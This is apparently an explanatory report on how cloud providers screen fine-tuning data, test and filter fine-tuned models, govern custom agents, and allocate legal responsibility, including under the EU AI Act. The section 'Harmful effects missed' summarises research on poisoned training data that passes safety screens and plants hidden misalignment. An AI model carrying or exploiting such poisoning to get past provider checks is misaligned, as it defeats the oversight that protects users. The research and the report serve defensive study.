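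Once a customer has access, the provider may screen her training file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness (a single category). If the scan finds content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer isn't charged, and she gets a message listing the categories. She can't change the thresholds, and any custom filters she uses elsewhere don't affect them. The guide lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 as the most advanced models customers can train, so it predates the current selection and some details may have changed.

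Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives customers less information. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells customers to make sure their data follows Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem persists. The message doesn't include a category or example, so someone with 5,000 emails would have to guess which ones caused the error.

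Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the process from naming a model to a status of "Succeeded" without mentioning any screening for harmful content, though Google may screen files without announcing it. Google Cloud does limit each file to 10 million text examples or one gigabyte. Thinking Machines Lab's terms are more explicit. They give the company the right to monitor customers' data but no obligation to do so, which means a customer's file may go unchecked.

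### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model's answers in 13 categories, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Hate; threatening hate; threatening harassment |
| Sex | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors |
| Self-harm | Instructions or encouragement; stated intent |
| Violence and crime | Violence; advice on illicit acts |
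| Ideology and guidance | Propaganda; advice that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Private information | Sensitive data; highly sensitive data |

If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. It suggests using those results to decide what training data to add. Its guide does not give the pass threshold for each category or the number of test questions.

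Microsoft tests the new model with simulated conversations, the same approach it uses for its base models. If the rate of harmful answers is too high in any of the four categories tested, the customer can't use the model and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft records only whether the model passed. The customer learns that the model failed on violence, for example, but has to work out which training examples might have caused the failure.

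A model can pass the provider's check even if training made it refuse fewer harmful requests, because a pass shows only that the model is below the provider's limit. For example, if the limit were 15% and training raised the share of harmful requests the model answers from 2% to 10%, both versions would pass and the customer would not be told about the change.

Adding categories makes a test more thorough but also creates more chances to reject a sound model. If a test wrongly fails a sound model in each category 1% of the time, and these errors are independent, a test with four categories blocks it about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), and a test with 13 categories about 12%. A provider can reduce these errors by loosening the thresholds, but more faulty models will then pass.

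OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well. However, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Evals, the company's own testing product, and directs users to Promptfoo instead.

Google offers an optional evaluation that runs when training finishes. The customer chooses what it measures, such as how fluent the answers are or how often they exactly match a reference answer. Unlike a content test, the evaluation could show whether the model does what the customer wants, but she again has to choose a metric that represents her goal.

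### Filters and penalties once people use the model

A platform may still filter the answers of a model that has passed its checks. Google Cloud has filters that customers can't configure, which it describes as a general safety net. It recommends that customers test their set-up with one set of harmful requests and another of harmless ones, so that they can count wrongful blocks as well as misses. The shop owner's harmless set should include questions about sharpening a cleaver.

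According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), customers with an approved business need can change the content moderation settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security on two of Amazon's Nova models. They can't remove controls such as those that protect children and privacy.

Amazon may run classifiers on users' messages and the model's answers for models built with Nova Forge, a service for customising Nova. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* warns that a customer may have to pay for a job that fails because the model's answers broke the rules. Microsoft does not charge customers when a safety check stops a training job.

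OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs more checks, or block an individual end user. At present, it restricts individual users for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so ordinary product questions, such as those about frying pans, are unlikely to trigger these measures.

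One customer's misuse can still affect the whole shop. OpenAI can block that customer alone only if the shop's software sends an identifier with each request. OpenAI recommends this but doesn't require it, and an owner who can't program may never learn about the option. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails questions about suspicious activity to the address on the account and may suspend an AWS customer who doesn't answer. An owner who signed up with an address she never checks could lose her assistant.

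Monitoring also affects her customers' privacy. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps most customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may read those that a classifier flags.

None of these filters apply to a model running on the owner's computer. Thinking Machines Lab may let customers download the open-weight models they have trained. The lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified versions of the models it releases itself, but a contract can't prevent a model from giving a prohibited answer.

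### Checks on assistants and agents

A custom assistant needs no training, so there is no training file to screen and no newly trained model to test. The provider's general rules and filters still apply, and a company's administrators may add their own controls. Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* recommends stricter controls as more people come to depend on an agent:

| Zone | Who builds the agent | Who uses it | Main controls |
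|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | The builder or their team | The agent stays private and can only read content that the builder can already open |
| 2 | People approved by the IT department | Other teams and departments | IT staff review the agent and manage where it runs |
| 3 | Professional developers | The whole organisation | The strongest security and the company's standard software procedures |

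In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, administrators can block individual connectors or data sources, or stop people from publishing agents that use generative AI. Microsoft also runs an automatic security assessment and warns builders of problems before they publish. It applies a similar policy to its own staff, with different controls for personal agents and agents meant for the whole company.

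This system suits an organisation that has an IT department. In a small shop, the owner would be both builder and administrator, so she would be approving her own agent. Even in a large company, an IT reviewer can more easily notice that an agent can open the payroll folder than that it has the returns policy wrong.

**Inherited permissions.** An agent's access also depends on decisions people made before the agent existed. Braintree's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026) gives the example of a Copilot Studio agent that answers questions from files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent shows each person only what that person may open. If somebody once shared a folder of salary data with the whole company, the agent will answer any employee's questions about salaries. Braintree sells advice on such problems and so has a reason to stress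 them, but the example follows from how the permissions work.

Since May 2026, Copilot Studio has given each new agent its own sign-in identity, which IT staff can restrict or switch off. They can also name a person accountable for the agent. However, if the builder of a shared agent leaves and the company deletes their account, the agent has no owner until an administrator assigns one. The logs can also be incomplete because they exclude some channels and omit the text of conversations, which is stored separately.

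**Sandbox-only building.** Microsoft has stricter rules in Business Central, its accounting and operations software. Lubenheimer's *Build Your Own Agent with the Custom Agent Designer* (2026), a practitioner's blog post from August, describes a tool for creating agents from written instructions. The agents could run only in a sandbox, a separate test copy of the company's system. They could not have more permissions than their creators, and a person had to review every outgoing message. A developer had to rebuild an agent in code before the company could use it in its live system. At the time, Microsoft planned to move the tool out of preview in October.

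These limits would have helped with the supplier agent that accepted 30 cm pans. In a sandbox it could not have placed a real order, and the owner would have seen its reply before it went out. She would still have had to notice that the larger pans didn't fit her lids.

### Harmless files rejected

Customers on OpenAI's forum have described files that its checks rejected for no apparent reason. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI refused to train GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models on a file, although GPT-3.5 had trained on it. The customer had run the examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very sensitive setting, and it flagged none of them. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a similar experience.

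The error message listed two possible reasons: too many examples broke OpenAI's policies, or the file was meant to produce a model that would break them. The second reason could apply even if each example looked innocent by itself, which would explain why checking the examples one at a time found nothing. But the message didn't specify which reason applied, so the customers couldn't tell whether to delete a few examples or start again.

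Two models trained on the same file can also get different results from the safety checks. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. A model trained on an earlier file had passed OpenAI's safety checks, but when the customer repeated the training with the same file and settings, the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was in the checks.

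Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a provider asks each model 100 questions and blocks any model that gives more than five bad answers. A model that answers badly 5% of the time will pass about 62% of such tests. If the customer trains and tests an equivalent model twice, there is a 24% chance that the first passes and the second fails.

These posts don't show how often the checks go wrong, because other people can't inspect the files and satisfied customers have little reason to post. We would also expect complaints about a fairly accurate screen if few people upload harmful files. Suppose one file in 1,000 is harmful, and the screen rejects 90% of harmful files and 1% of harmless ones. About 92% of the files it rejects will then be harmless.

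### Harmful effects missed

Two studies from late 2026 show that screening training data isn't enough. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that flawed data that had little effect on its own could create a hidden problem in small models when mixed with clean data. A screen that judges each example separately would have difficulty detecting this.

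In both studies, researchers designed the data to cause harm, so the results are more relevant to deliberate attacks than to a shop training a model on its old emails. But screening can also miss accidental damage, because earlier experiments showed that harmless examples can weaken refusals even when a content classifier flags none of them. Researchers have built filters to detect this effect, but the providers' guides describe scans for harmful content.

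Testing the finished model is therefore a necessary second check. It can catch damage from any cause if the test questions bring it out. A provider that sends every customer's model the same questions could easily miss a fault that appears only in one customer's business, such as the fault in the model trained on poisonous fish recipes.

### Faulty systems that would pass

Even a perfect content check would miss most of the mistakes the shop owner is likely to make. The clearest case is her AutoML model for predicting cancellations, which produces no text to check. Suppose she instead fine-tuned a language model to read a customer's record and answer "leave" or "stay", and it learned to answer "stay" every time. It would never identify a customer who was going to leave, but it would still pass OpenAI's checks in all 13 categories. If she used Google's optional evaluation to measure how often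 the answers exactly matched the records, the model would score 98%, because 98% of customers stay.

A content filter would not have caught the refund assistant's mistaken refund for the used casserole dish, because the email was polite and discussed only cookware. Requiring a person to approve outgoing messages could have caught it, because the owner knows her policy and would have seen the refund before the customer did. A spending limit would work without anyone knowing the policy, but it would only cap the loss. Similarly, when an agent does something foolish, Lubenheimer almost always finds from the log that the instructions were at fault.

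The clinical grader is a less straightforward case because its subject is sensitive. OpenAI's category for advice that breaks its policies might catch some of the padded answers that the grader scored too highly. But that category covers only whether advice is allowed, so a padded, wrong answer could still pass if it broke no policy.

Thinking Machines Lab also forbids customers to upload legally protected data, including health information. A doctor who uploaded real patients' cases could therefore break the lab's rules even with a perfect grader. The rule doesn't address grading quality, so it would allow invented cases that were badly graded.

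It would be unreasonable to expect a provider to know a shop's returns policy. Google Cloud lists irrelevant or inaccurate answers as a separate risk from harmful content. AWS's *Responsible use* tells customers to judge whether a model's answers are accurate and appropriate for their purpose, and to add human oversight where the system helps make important decisions. A provider could do more by asking each customer for a few difficult cases and the replies they want, then testing the model on those cases before release. The casserole email would be a good case to include, but the owner would have to think of it.

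### Who is responsible under the contract

The contracts leave most of the responsibility with the customer. AWS's abuse-detection guide makes customers responsible for what they and their users enter and for what the model produces. Thinking Machines Lab makes them responsible for ensuring their data is "appropriate and sufficient" for their purposes, and it accepts no liability for the creation of a fine-tuned model. If someone sues the lab over a customer's model, the customer must cover the lab's costs. With some exceptions, such as fraud and gross negligence, each side's total liability is capped at $100 or the customer's last 12 months of fees, whichever is greater.

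Some terms could surprise a non-expert. For example, Thinking Machines Lab prohibits customers from presenting the model's output as human-written. An owner could break that rule by training a model to sound like her, running it on the lab's service and signing its replies with her own name.

Providers accept some risks. AWS, for instance, protects customers, without a financial cap, against claims that the output of a generally available Nova model infringes intellectual property. This protection would help if the assistant reproduced someone else's copyrighted recipe, but not if it gave away a casserole dish.

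### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes such a model also becomes a provider, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). In guidelines published in summer 2025, the European Commission said it will treat whoever modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

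The European Commission uses computing power as a practical test. In April 2026, its *General FAQ* gave the threshold as more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Customers often won't know how much was used. In that case, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most capable models and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

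The shop owner is nowhere near either figure. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per weight for each token. If she trains a model with 70 billion weights on 50 replies of 300 tokens each, and repeats them five times, the total is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 75,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶,

which is about a million times below the lower threshold. With 50,000 replies, she would still be about a thousand times below it. The Commission expects more modifiers to reach the thresholds in future, but an ordinary customer would need an enormous budget to do so.

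Computing power is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe, since fine-tuning on only 100 examples weakened refusals in some experiments. The rule does spare small businesses from duties designed for companies that build models from scratch, and leaves those duties with the original developer.

A customer can still be the provider of an AI system, which is a product or service built on a model. *General-purpose AI models*, from the law firm CMS, concludes that a company offering a system under its own brand is that system's provider, even if its fine-tuning is too modest to make it a provider of the model as well. The company's duties then depend largely on what the system is for.

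Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system regardless of the computing threshold. This happens if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic that turned a general chatbot into a tool for diagnosing patients could take on a provider's duties without training the model.
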